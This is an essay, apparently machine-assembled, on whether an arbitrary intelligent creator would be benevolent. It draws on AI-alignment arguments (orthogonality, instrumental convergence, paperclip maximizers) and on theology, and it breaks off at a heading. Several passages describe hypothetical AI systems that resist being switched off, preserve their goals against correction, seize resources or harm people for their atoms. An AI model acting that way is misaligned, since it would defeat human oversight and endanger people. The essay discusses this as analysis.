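# Would an arbitrary artificial mind be benevolent, and what does that imply about a creator?

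## The question and the ideas it depends on

The question of the arbitrary mind is whether we should expect a mind to care about the beings it creates if all we know about it is that it is intelligent. Philosophers of religion face this question because many arguments for God's existence, even if they succeed, establish only a designer or a first cause and leave its character open. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, face a version of it when they ask what a very capable artificial mind would want if nobody had managed to shape its goals. A common answer among them is that it would probably have no interest in human welfare. If that answer is right about minds in general, it should also apply to a mind that made a universe.

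"Intelligence" here means only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A highly intelligent creator is therefore very good at getting what it wants, whatever that is.

### Mind space

Mind space is the set of all minds that could exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, mapped it as a sphere in Read the Sequences' *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All humans fit into a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much from one another. The dot lies inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be far cleverer than people but would still be persons in a sense that people could recognise. A larger region of posthuman minds surrounds the ellipse and includes whatever a transhuman mind might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds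 minds-in-general, including artificial intelligences too strange to count even as posthuman.

Yudkowsky then places the whole sphere inside a larger space of optimization processes, meaning anything that steers towards particular outcomes, whether or not it thinks. Natural selection, which is near the bottom of that space, produces complicated organisms by copying, mutation and death, and has no attitude towards any of them. On the ordinary scientific account it also made us, so at least one real maker of minds has no kindness. But natural selection is not itself a mind, so the example does not settle the question.

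People judge how much minds can differ by comparing people with one another, and Bostrom thinks this gives them the wrong scale. His example is Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the British slapstick comedian. Their personalities seem about as different as two personalities can be, but an observer who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose. Under a microscope the brains would look even more alike, with the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. In the space of all possible minds, the two are close together. Yudkowsky says two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, since the person and the petunia at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine in their cells that has hardly changed in two billion years.

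An evolved alien's motives would probably fall somewhere between a human's and an artificial mind's. Bostrom would not be surprised if the alien cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

The usual error in thinking about such minds is to imagine oneself in their place. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, without asking whether a giant insect would notice it. Someone who expects a creator to be kind because kindness is so plainly good may be making the same mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether goodness, unlike attractiveness,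 gives every mind that understands it at least some motivation to be good.

Yudkowsky uses the map to warn against claiming that all minds have some trait, or that none do. If we count only minds whose design can be described in a trillion bits, there are up to two to the trillionth power of them, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim that every one of these minds does something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. So it is reckless to assert either that any intelligent creator would be kind or that none would be. The map is good evidence that nearly every sort of mind is possible, but it doesn't give probabilities, because the size of a region in a diagram is not the chance of meeting a mind from that region. Working out that chance requires a measure, a rule that assigns probabilities to the members of a set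 of possibilities.

### What a creator might want

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker would also want metal, energy and its own survival, but only because they help it make paperclips.

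A benevolent creator values the welfare of the beings it creates as an end in itself. A malevolent creator wants them to fare badly, also as an end in itself. An indifferent creator gives their welfare no weight either way. Suppose each has made creatures that can feel pain, and a plague breaks out among them. Their suffering gives the benevolent creator a reason to end the plague, even if nothing else it wants depends on the outcome. The malevolent creator has a reason to spread the plague and would give something up to do so. The indifferent creator will cure its creatures if it needs healthy workers, ignore them if it does not, and take them apart if their bodies are useful as raw material. The standard example of indifference, which appears in an exchange about AI at Econlib (2016), is a paperclip maximizer. It does not hate anyone, but people consist of atoms that could become paperclips,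 so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

Benevolence in this sense is a fairly low bar, because a mind can give weight to others' welfare without that weight being decisive. The blogger Philosophy Bear, in *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, imagines a scientist who runs our world as a computer simulation. When one of the people inside it complains, she replies that her computing budget is limited and that she would lose it if she produced nothing except bliss, but that she has made sure every life in the simulation is worth living. She is benevolent, though far from perfectly good, if she did this for the sake of the people in the simulation, and indifferent if she did it to satisfy whoever pays for the computer, but they could not tell which motive she had.

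Philosophy Bear also remarks that a creator "beyond good and evil" would be evil in practical terms. That may be fair from the creature's point of view, but an estimate of how likely each kind of mind is should separate indifference from malevolence. Malevolence requires a quite specific goal, one that refers to creatures and their suffering, whereas a mind can be indifferent to its creatures while wanting almost anything else. If benevolent minds are rare because benevolence is so specific, then malevolent minds should be rare for the same reason.

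### Three kinds of creator

The God of theism is an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good person who made the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* adds to this definition that God exists necessarily, is perfectly rational and keeps everything else in existence. Because goodness is part of the definition, nobody who accepts theism has to ask whether the creator is kind. The remaining doubt is about how probable it is that a being with all those attributes exists.

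A minimal designer is a mind that made the universe, with nothing assumed about its character. Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, draws the same distinction between a mere cosmic designer and "theism proper", and cites several philosophers who think very little follows from the first. Graham Oppy doubts that we can conclude much about what kind of universe such a designer would be likely to produce. Simon Friederich sees no reason to assume that a mind radically unlike any we know would prefer humans to exist. Elliott Sober holds that the further a supposed designer departs from the human case, the less we know about how to infer design at all. If we are this ignorant, Donahue suggests, the designer might prefer a universe with a single iron atom, or one with fourteen argon atoms scattered over billions of light years.

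An argument may establish that something designed the natural world without establishing that the designer is a perfectly good God. Hendricks and Mooney discuss this old difficulty for theists, called the gap problem, in *The Gap in the Evil God Challenge*, and note that David Hume pressed it in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. They consider the evil-god challenge, which asks why belief in a good God is more reasonable than belief in an equally powerful evil one, to be a special case of the gap problem.

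A simulator is a being that runs a computer simulation containing conscious minds. Philosophy Bear, drawing on Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, gives roughly this argument for taking simulators seriously. Life inside a good enough simulation would feel the same as life outside one. If humanity survives for a few more centuries, it will probably run a vast number of simulations of its own past, and the people in them will far outnumber the people who originally lived through it. Anyone who cannot tell which group they belong to should therefore think they are probably simulated. A simulator would be our creator, would have enormous power over us and could know a great deal about our lives. These are divine attributes, but they do not imply goodness. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) argues that if we live in a simulation, the world's badness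 would look like either deliberate cruelty or callous disregard by its makers.

Barry Dainton, in *Natural Evil*, finds some relief in the same thought. Suffering is hard to reconcile with a maker who is all-powerful and maximally good, but much easier to reconcile with makers who are neither. Unlike the other two kinds of creator, simulators also have a past. They might be our descendants, or evolved beings of another kind, in which case treating them as random draws from mind space would ignore information.

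### Priors and likelihoods

Since nobody can inspect a creator directly, the argument has to run on probabilities. A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question. A likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two. For rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, with P(H | E) standing for the probability of H once E is known, it runs:

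P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

Poker provides an example, and Donahue uses it for a similar purpose. Suppose a dealer deals himself a royal flush, the best possible hand. An honest dealer gets one about once in 650,000 deals. Suppose also that a cheat would give himself one in every ten deals, and that before the game you thought there was one chance in a thousand that this dealer cheats. Multiplying the ratio of the likelihoods, about 65,000 to 1, by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 65 to 1 that he is cheating. If you had begun with one chance in a million, because he is an old friend, the same hand would leave you only about 6 per cent sure.

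Now suppose he had dealt himself the eight of diamonds, the five of hearts, the three of diamonds, the ace of hearts and the seven of clubs. That exact hand is even rarer than a royal flush, at one in about 2.6 million. It should not make you suspicious, because a cheat is no more likely to choose it than chance is to produce it. Donahue argues that improbability under chance is never enough by itself to support design. We must also know something about what the designer would want, as we do with cheats at poker.

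It is much less clear that we do with creators. The motive prior is the set of probabilities someone gives to a creator's possible motives before looking at what it made. A person who thinks an unknown creator is very unlikely to be benevolent has a low motive prior for benevolence. The state of the world then raises or lowers that probability, depending on how probable that state is under each motive.

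### The argument in steps

The question took this form on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. One commenter there supposed that a superintelligent creator would be approximately moral, since it would have given us roughly its own morality. Another could not see what would motivate a superintelligence to create beings like us, and thought that if one had, it was no more likely to have given us its own morality than some other. In a separate discussion, a commenter who took the order of the universe as evidence for God conceded that this order was compatible with a "Paperclipper God", and proposed to check by looking at what the universe contains. The commenter found far too few paperclips, but plenty of beetles and planets neatly sorted into groups around stars.

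The check is a sound use of Bayes' rule, but the rule can do little without a prior over the creator's motives. A shortage of paperclips is strong evidence against a creator that wants paperclips, but it is no evidence against the sorter of planets, and for any universe there is some possible mind that wanted exactly that universe. To say that the planet-sorter is less probable than a creator who wanted company, we need a view about which motives were probable in the first place. The sceptical argument below supplies such a view. Section titles in brackets show where each step is tested.

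1. Intelligence does not settle a mind's final goals. This is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. (*Whether intelligence brings good values with it*)
2. Knowing every moral truth would not settle them either. (*Whether complete moral knowledge would make a mind good*)
3. Benevolent minds are a very small part of mind space, so a mind about which we know only that it is intelligent is probably not benevolent. (*From possible minds to probable minds*; *What existing AI systems show about the claim*)
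4. Values like ours, kindness included, need an origin like ours, and the maker of a universe would not have had one. (*Whether kindness needs a humanlike origin*; *What existing AI systems show about the claim*; *Creators who were themselves evolved or built*)
5. It follows from the first four steps that the motive prior should give little probability to benevolence.
6. A universe with conscious life in it is evidence for a creator only so far as a creator would be likely to want one, and most of the motives a mind could have give it no reason to. (*How a creator's motives enter the case for a creator*)
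7. A good creator is therefore improbable, and if anything did make the universe, it was more probably indifferent to us. (*Whether a good creator is more probable than an evil or indifferent one*)

Someone who believes in a good creator could easily grant the first two steps, because they only concern which minds are possible, and the possibility of an indifferent creator is no evidence that we have one. But not every theist would grant them. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, whose reasoning Hendricks and Mooney set out, holds that a being with unlimited knowledge and power and no irrational desires would see what is best and do it. If he is right, the argument fails at step 2 for the God of theism, but it could still succeed against a designer whose knowledge or freedom is limited.

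## Whether intelligence brings good values with it

Bostrom argues from the orthogonality thesis that we cannot assume a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds human abilities, would have the humility and concern for others that people associate with human wisdom. His argument bears on the question of a creator because a mind able to make a universe would have to be extremely intelligent, and many people expect it to be good for that reason.

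### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that a mind could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. On this view, a brilliant mind could have counting sand as its final goal.

"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. A goal also has to guide a mind's decisions before it counts as that mind's goal, and this may take some intelligence. An intelligent mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. His counterexamples include an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe,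 and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is. None of these exceptions rules out an indifferent creator, because counting sand is a simple goal that needs little memory and doesn't concern the counter's own intelligence.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense of skill at choosing means, and avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers expect a rational agent to have reasonable ends as well. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, but not at all about those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be intelligent in the narrow sense, and plan skillfully so that all his painful operations happen on Tuesdays.

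David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that rain is coming will fetch an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a mind could learn many facts about its creatures without coming to care about them, which supports the thesis. Many philosophers disagree, and think some beliefs about what is good do motivate the people who hold them. Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could still be true. A mind might have standing desires so strong that they override any motive its beliefs produce. However intelligent it is, it might never acquire the motivating beliefs, because skill at planning does not require them. Or its constitution might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires. The second possibility does not apply to the God of theism, who is all-knowing and so could not lack a true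 belief.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong points out that intelligent scientists have differed widely in character. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. Armstrong treats this only as a hint that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, and it is a weak one because all of them were human. He mainly argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

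Armstrong starts with ideal agents. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, and no other agent can do this better by more than a fixed amount. We can give AIXI a goal by attaching a signal that rewards it whenever the world matches that goal. AIXI searches for good plans in the same way whatever the signal rewards. Armstrong also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a decent grasp of physics, advising an obedient agent inside it. Either design could be given any measurable goal.

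No computer could run AIXI, but a creator does not have to fit inside the world it makes, so it may be closer to an ideal agent than any machine we could build. A more important weakness of the example, where kindness is concerned, is the limit on what AIXI can care about. Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis* that a computable version could care only about what reaches its senses, such as the reward signal. It would be hard to adapt it to want diamonds to exist in the world, and presumably just as hard to adapt it to want its creatures to fare well. If we rewarded it for keeping them healthy, a faked health report would satisfy it equally, so it would be indifferent to them. Yudkowsky claims only that at least one suitable design exists for each manageable goal, and he does not expect every design to suit every goal.

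Armstrong then moves to agents that could exist in our world. Suppose we ask an ideal agent with some goal G to design a physically possible machine that pursues G as effectively as it can. If it succeeds, the design exists, and it does not matter that the designer is imaginary. To deny the thesis, someone has to name a goal G and hold that no efficient real-world algorithm could have it. They must then accept several other things:

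- A designer with unlimited time and intelligence would fail to produce such a machine.
- A human society that spent a million years and huge resources on the task would fail too.
- No course of training and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce one.
- A rich human society, or an alien one, could not pursue G effectively even if it badly wanted to.

Armstrong thinks the claim about human societies contradicts everything we know about people, who will organise themselves for almost any purpose if the reward or threat is large enough. The thought experiment shows how much someone has to believe to doubt that the machine could exist, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because they will also doubt that the designer could find it.

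The rest of Armstrong's case is about minds that humans could build, which matters here if our creator might be a machine in somebody's laboratory. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an AI copied from a human brain could have any of them. Engineers could also combine a capable program with a crude overseer that threatens to erase it whenever progress towards some chosen goal slows down. For superhuman machines, his best argument is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions and do so accurately. Suppose we connect an oracle to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The ordinary AI asks the oracle what each of its possible actions would lead to and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they are a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence must bring good values therefore has to say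 that nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence needs an oracle's ability to foresee consequences.

### Three claims under one name

People use "orthogonality" for at least three different claims. The weakest is that, for almost any goal, a highly intelligent mind with that goal is possible. This is the claim Armstrong's argument supports.

A bolder claim is that combining intelligence with a strange goal brings no extra difficulty. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that rich aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat and to do useful research along the way. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problem, so it should be able to solve it at least as well. The claim would be false if the agent needed a blind spot to stop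 it noticing how pointless paperclips are, since a blind spot would probably make it less intelligent. Goals that nobody could achieve for any fee, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, do not count against the claim. The same reasoning applies to kindness, because if we could work out how to help a population of creatures for a fee, a mind that cared about them could do it without one. Orthogonality therefore supports the possibility of a benevolent creator as much as that of an indifferent one.

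The boldest claim is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, so knowing how intelligent a mind is doesn't help us predict its goals. This is stronger than a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Suppose we draw one design at random from a hypothetical collection of 500 brilliant minds and 500 dull ones, and learn that it is brilliant. If the claim is true, learning this doesn't change the probability that the mind has any particular goal.

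| Benevolent among the 500 brilliant | Benevolent among the 500 dull | Chance that our brilliant mind is benevolent | Does intelligence tell us anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 5 | 90% | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 1% | No |
| 450 | 450 | 90% | No |

Bare possibility holds in every row, because each collection contains some brilliant minds that are benevolent and some that are not. That is not enough for the sceptic, since in the top row the mind we drew is still probably kind. The bottom row shows that a lack of correlation is not enough either. The argument about random minds works only if something like the middle row is true, where intelligence is no sign of benevolence and benevolence is rare. How rare it is depends on the measure over possible minds.

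Bostrom and Armstrong argue for neither of these further claims. Armstrong's arguments are all about which agents could exist, although he says at one point that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, which can sound like a denial of correlation. The claim of no extra difficulty indirectly helps the sceptic a little. If highly intelligent, indifferent minds needed a blind spot, we might expect fewer of them, so showing that they don't need one removes a reason to expect highly intelligent minds to be kind.

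### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine the argument that AI endangers humanity because superintelligent AI would escape our control and could have any goal. They think this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine would need general intelligence, the wide-ranging kind that people have, to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The sceptical argument about a creator is open to the same objection, because a universe-maker would need a very broad understanding of what it was doing, while the orthogonality thesis is about skill at choosing means.

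Müller and Cannon explain the difference by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Similarly, someone playing chess with a small child can see that winning isn't the point and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, it realises that it could bribe its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing a person hurts them, which is a reason not to do it. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why the program would have the first kind of insight but not the second.

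The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent mind can by definition reflect on its goals, though it is unclear how often it would. To decide whether one goal is better than another, it needs a standard, and until it has decided, its only standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will judge both options by how many paperclips they lead to, so it will nearly always keep its original goal.

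He also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a mind. The mind may be able to consider the thought, or it may be able to conclude that the thought is true. More intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and a clever Go program's intelligence will lead it to reject that claim.

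Müller and Cannon could answer that this is not what "better" means. Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind could discover and would then act on. He doubts this objection from moral realism but doesn't claim to have refuted it. If we set it aside, his reply seems right. People revise their goals, as Müller and Cannon say, but usually by appealing to something else they already care about. The adult who lets the child win already wanted the child to have a good time. A mind with no such concern could reconsider its task repeatedly and still find no reason to be kind.

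Reserving the word "intelligent" for minds with reasonable goals would not help. Yudkowsky observes that a paperclip maximizer able to enclose a star in solar collectors would be just as powerful whatever we called it. A creator's power would likewise not depend on whether we called it intelligent.

### Minds with a reason to change their goals

Häggström's reply assumes that a mind will normally protect its final goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want anyone murdered and can see that the pill would lead to murders.

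*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general principle. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. An agent that has abandoned its goal no longer has that goal, so abandoning it need not be irrational in this sense. This objection may not apply to Gandhi, who still has his goal when he considers the pill. But even if the objection is right and clever minds can let their goals drift, they would still need some reason to drift towards kindness. Armstrong makes a similar point about people who expect machines to lose the goals we give them. It is not clear, he argues, why the machines should all end up with the same goal instead of many different ones.

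Bargaining gives a mind a more definite reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer captured by a stronger AI that can read its code and wants to preserve ecosystems. The stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the maximizer rewrites its own goal to ecosystem preservation. Since the offer would result in more paperclips, the maximizer accepts and stops caring about them.

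*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) sets out when an agent should be expected to change its own goals. The change has to look worthwhile by the agent's old goals, the agent has to care how others will treat it, and the others have to be able to see its goals at least partly. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward for a favour. Once she has done the favour, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, so Alice does not believe the promise and refuses. If the AI can visibly rewrite itself so that it hates breaking its word, she will trust it, and it will be better off even by its old goals.

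One paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximizer that fears its programmers will switch it off. It starts to give real weight to their wishes, then to the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check this. By the time it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. By the definition used here, it has become benevolent, although it started out indifferent and changed for purely selfish reasons.

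How far this threatens orthogonality depends on how powerful a mind is compared with the agents around it. Miller and colleagues think the thesis applies in full to an agent far more powerful than anything around it. An agent with a few strong neighbours will probably adjust its goals somewhat. If many equals compete for the means of survival and the slightest disadvantage is fatal, each will give up almost all its original goals to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy, unless they can agree to limit the competition. Under such competition, high intelligence may be compatible with only a narrow range of goals.

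A solitary creator is at the opposite extreme. Before it makes anything, it has nobody to bargain with, and afterwards its creatures cannot read its mind or threaten it. Simulators might live among rivals and learn to care about their allies, but the people inside a simulation have little to offer as allies. They might still benefit indirectly. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI expecting to meet its equals one day could treat life on Earth well to show them what sort of agent it is, and a simulator could treat its creatures well for the same reason. That would not make the simulator benevolent unless, like the AI in the story, it had come to value their welfare for its own sake.

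### Why an indifferent mind may still do harm

If intelligence does not reveal a mind's goals, we need another way to predict what it will do. Bostrom suggests that we may know what its designers wanted, we may know that it was copied from a human mind, or we might work out what would be useful to it whatever its goals. A minimal designer has no known designers or template, so we can use only the third method.

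Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Almost any agent will achieve its goals better if it survives, keeps those goals, becomes more intelligent, and acquires better technology and more resources. Even a modest-sounding goal can give an agent a use for more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use any spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check is less useful than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do with the resources, it never has a reason to stop.

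This is why indifference can be dangerous. Like the paperclip maximizer, a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi would have reason to harm people, because it could use their atoms and they might try to switch it off. It may treat them well while that is the best way to get more decimals, but it will stop as soon as destroying them would yield more, so its earlier good conduct is no guide to its later behaviour. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares also discuss the worry that agents with harmless goals could do serious harm as a side effect of pursuing them.

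Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea mathematically. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He then considers an agent about whose goals we know almost nothing. Every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and it could have any preferences except valuing all outcomes equally. Given a choice between two positions, the agent is more likely than not to take one that offers everything the other does and something more. It is practically certain to take one that extends its options in every direction.

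Most real choices involve giving something up, and then power may predict very little about which option an agent will prefer. In a case adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, an agent chooses between two positions, and there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance. An agent that likes every outcome but one should choose the first position, because it can rule out the outcome it dislikes and be certain of a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, which gives that outcome a chance of one half rather than one third. We can't say which position an agent will prefer unless we know which outcomes it likes.

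*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic doubt about Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The article argues that neither an account based on probability nor one based on fit can support the dangerous kind of convergence.

Tarsney finds power-seeking easiest to predict in agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An all-powerful creator would already have that ability. It would gain nothing by taking its creatures apart for materials and have no reason to fear them. Bostrom's argument therefore applies much better to a simulator with limited computing power than to a creator with no limits. An unlimited creator could still be dangerous if it were indifferent. It would make whatever universe suited its purposes and leave in any resulting suffering,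 because removing the suffering would not serve those purposes.

### What a link between intelligence and values would show

Some writers think intelligence and values are connected in practice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because the scenario completely separates intelligence from values. The paper argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. This may well be true of animals. But an organism can need to survive without caring about anyone else's welfare, and the way evolved minds work does not limit what other kinds of mind could want.

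A connection between intelligence and values could also make kindness less likely. Yudkowsky reports, though he is not sure he has the view right, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to only some goals remaining stable in a powerful machine that reflects on itself. The stable goals might include simple ones about the machine's own sensory data and exclude friendliness to humans. In that case, a highly intelligent machine would be less likely to be kind than the size of mind space alone would suggest.

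Both suggestions are about minds that come from a particular process, evolution in one case and machine training in the other, but nobody knows what process, if any, would produce the maker of a universe. If the orthogonality thesis is true, learning that our universe had an intelligent maker would not settle whether the maker cared about us, or make either answer probable.

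## Whether complete moral knowledge would make a mind good

Häggström could not rule out moral truths that would motivate any mind intelligent enough to discover them. Many theists think such truths motivate at least God's mind. They argue that a creator with unlimited knowledge and power would have to be good, in which case a good creator would not be a lucky draw from the space of possible minds.

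The argument combines two views about ethics. Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants, so there are moral facts for the creator to know. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motive to do it, so a creator who knew what was right would have at least some motive to act on that knowledge. The argument needs both views, because without internalism the creator could know that torture is wrong and have no motive to avoid it. The creator could also be motivated by moral judgements that we would find horrible if realism is false and no facts make some judgements correct.

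### Swinburne's derivation

Swinburne (2022), in *God’s Moral Goodness*, does not begin by defining God as good. He begins with an everlasting person who can do anything logically possible, which he considers the simplest kind of person that could explain the universe, and he derives goodness from power. The steps are roughly these:

1. An omnipotent person is not influenced by inclinations it did not choose. It decides what to do solely from what it knows about the actions open to it.
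2. It knows which of those actions are morally good, bad or indifferent, and which are better than others.
3. Believing an action to be good involves having some motivation to do it, and believing one action to be better than another involves having more motivation to do the better one.
4. People who know what is best sometimes do something else, because they give in to non-rational inclinations that they did not choose.
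5. An omnipotent person has no such inclinations, so it does the best action whenever there is one.

The argument assumes moral realism at step 2 and internalism at step 3. Swinburne defends step 3 by arguing that nobody would have the concept of moral goodness unless believing an action to be good inclined them to do it. But step 3 is stronger than ordinary internalism, because it also requires that the higher an action ranks, the stronger the motive to do it. If only ordinary internalism were true of a creator, the creator could know that it ought to end a plague, feel slightly inclined to do so, and still go on counting sand.

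The conclusion also needs a qualification, because sometimes there is no best action. Swinburne thinks stars are good, so however many God made, more would have been better. In such cases, the most God can do is a good action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* describes a dispute about whether a being that could always have made a better world can be perfectly good. The creatures in such a world would have less cause to complain, since Swinburne's God still never does anything bad.

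I think step 1 is the weakest. A paperclip maximizer's desire for paperclips is the kind of inclination that the step excludes, and it isn't obvious why unlimited power should exclude it. An omnipotent person could perhaps delete any desire it didn't want, but, as Häggström argued, a paperclip maximizer would not want to delete its desire for paperclips. Swinburne could reply that a person ruled by an unchosen desire is not fully in control, and so is not omnipotent. That is a reasonable account of omnipotence, but it means that a being able to make any universe it liked would not count as omnipotent if it were ruled by an unchosen desire for paperclips. We would still have to ask whether our creator was a being of that kind.

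The philosopher Peter Forrest gives a different argument, on which a creator with no character at all would act well. A creator would need a cruel streak to be cruel, and would need to like paperclips to fill space with them. Without any traits or desires of this sort, the creator would be guided only by the reasons for and against each action, and a creature's suffering is a reason to help it. The sceptic treats kindness as one specific goal among an enormous number, but on Forrest's argument a mind needs no specific goals to act well.

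A follower of Hume would say that beliefs move nobody without a desire. If so, a mind with no desires would presumably never do anything, including make a universe. Forrest's argument therefore requires that reasons can move a mind that has no prior desires. Even if they can, the argument concerns one very unusual mind. Most minds in mind space have some sort of character, and we can't infer that a maker had none from the fact that it made a universe.

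### Why an all-powerful mind might never need to do wrong

The philosopher T. J. Mawson arrives at God's goodness by asking why people do wrong. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that to sin is to fall short in action, and on the usual reading he attributed this failure to ignorance or weakness of will. Mawson (2002), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, thinks people can also do wrong without either. He imagines a Mr A, who wants to leave his wife for Ms B but would lose half his assets in a divorce. Mr A works out the probabilities, takes his wife sailing, pushes her overboard and claims the life insurance. He knows that murder is wrong, and no passion overwhelms him. He wants something he cannot get by decent means, and judges that it matters more than doing right.

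An all-powerful and all-knowing being would have none of these three causes of wrongdoing, because it would not be ignorant or weak-willed and could get whatever it wanted by decent means. Mawson (2005), in *Freedom, human and divine*, gives the milder example of a tutor who skips a tutorial to go to the pub. The ability to neglect his duty is useful to the tutor because he doesn't have time to do everything he wants. If he had unlimited power, he could teach the tutorial and have the drink.

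This is also Mawson's answer to the worry that a God who cannot do wrong is less powerful than we are. Whether an ability is a power or a liability depends on one's situation. Seneca tells of a captured Spartan boy who killed himself rather than be a slave. The ability to kill himself gave the boy some power because he had no other way out. If he could have seized his captors' weapons and escaped, that ability would have been a liability. Mawson thinks the ability to do wrong is likewise useful to people with limited means but would be a defect in God.

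Mawson's argument can be adapted to rely on a weaker form of internalism than Swinburne's does. If a creator can help its creatures without giving up anything else it wants, even a very faint motive to help them will be enough. An omnipotent being whose main aim was to count grains of sand could count every grain and also cure the plague. So if knowing moral truths brings any motivation at all, unlimited power makes it much more likely that the creator will act on it.

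But some goals cannot be achieved decently, however powerful the agent is. Mawson says that nobody can want to do less than goodness demands as an end in itself, and that people do wrong only as a means to something else. This may be true, but a malevolent creator need not be aiming at wrongness. It wants its creatures to be in agony, and it cannot innocently bring that about. Similarly, a creator that wanted to watch animals really struggle against starvation would have to starve them. These creators would have to give up what they want in order to be kind, and a faint moral motive might not be enough to make them do so.

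### The same reasoning applied to superhuman minds

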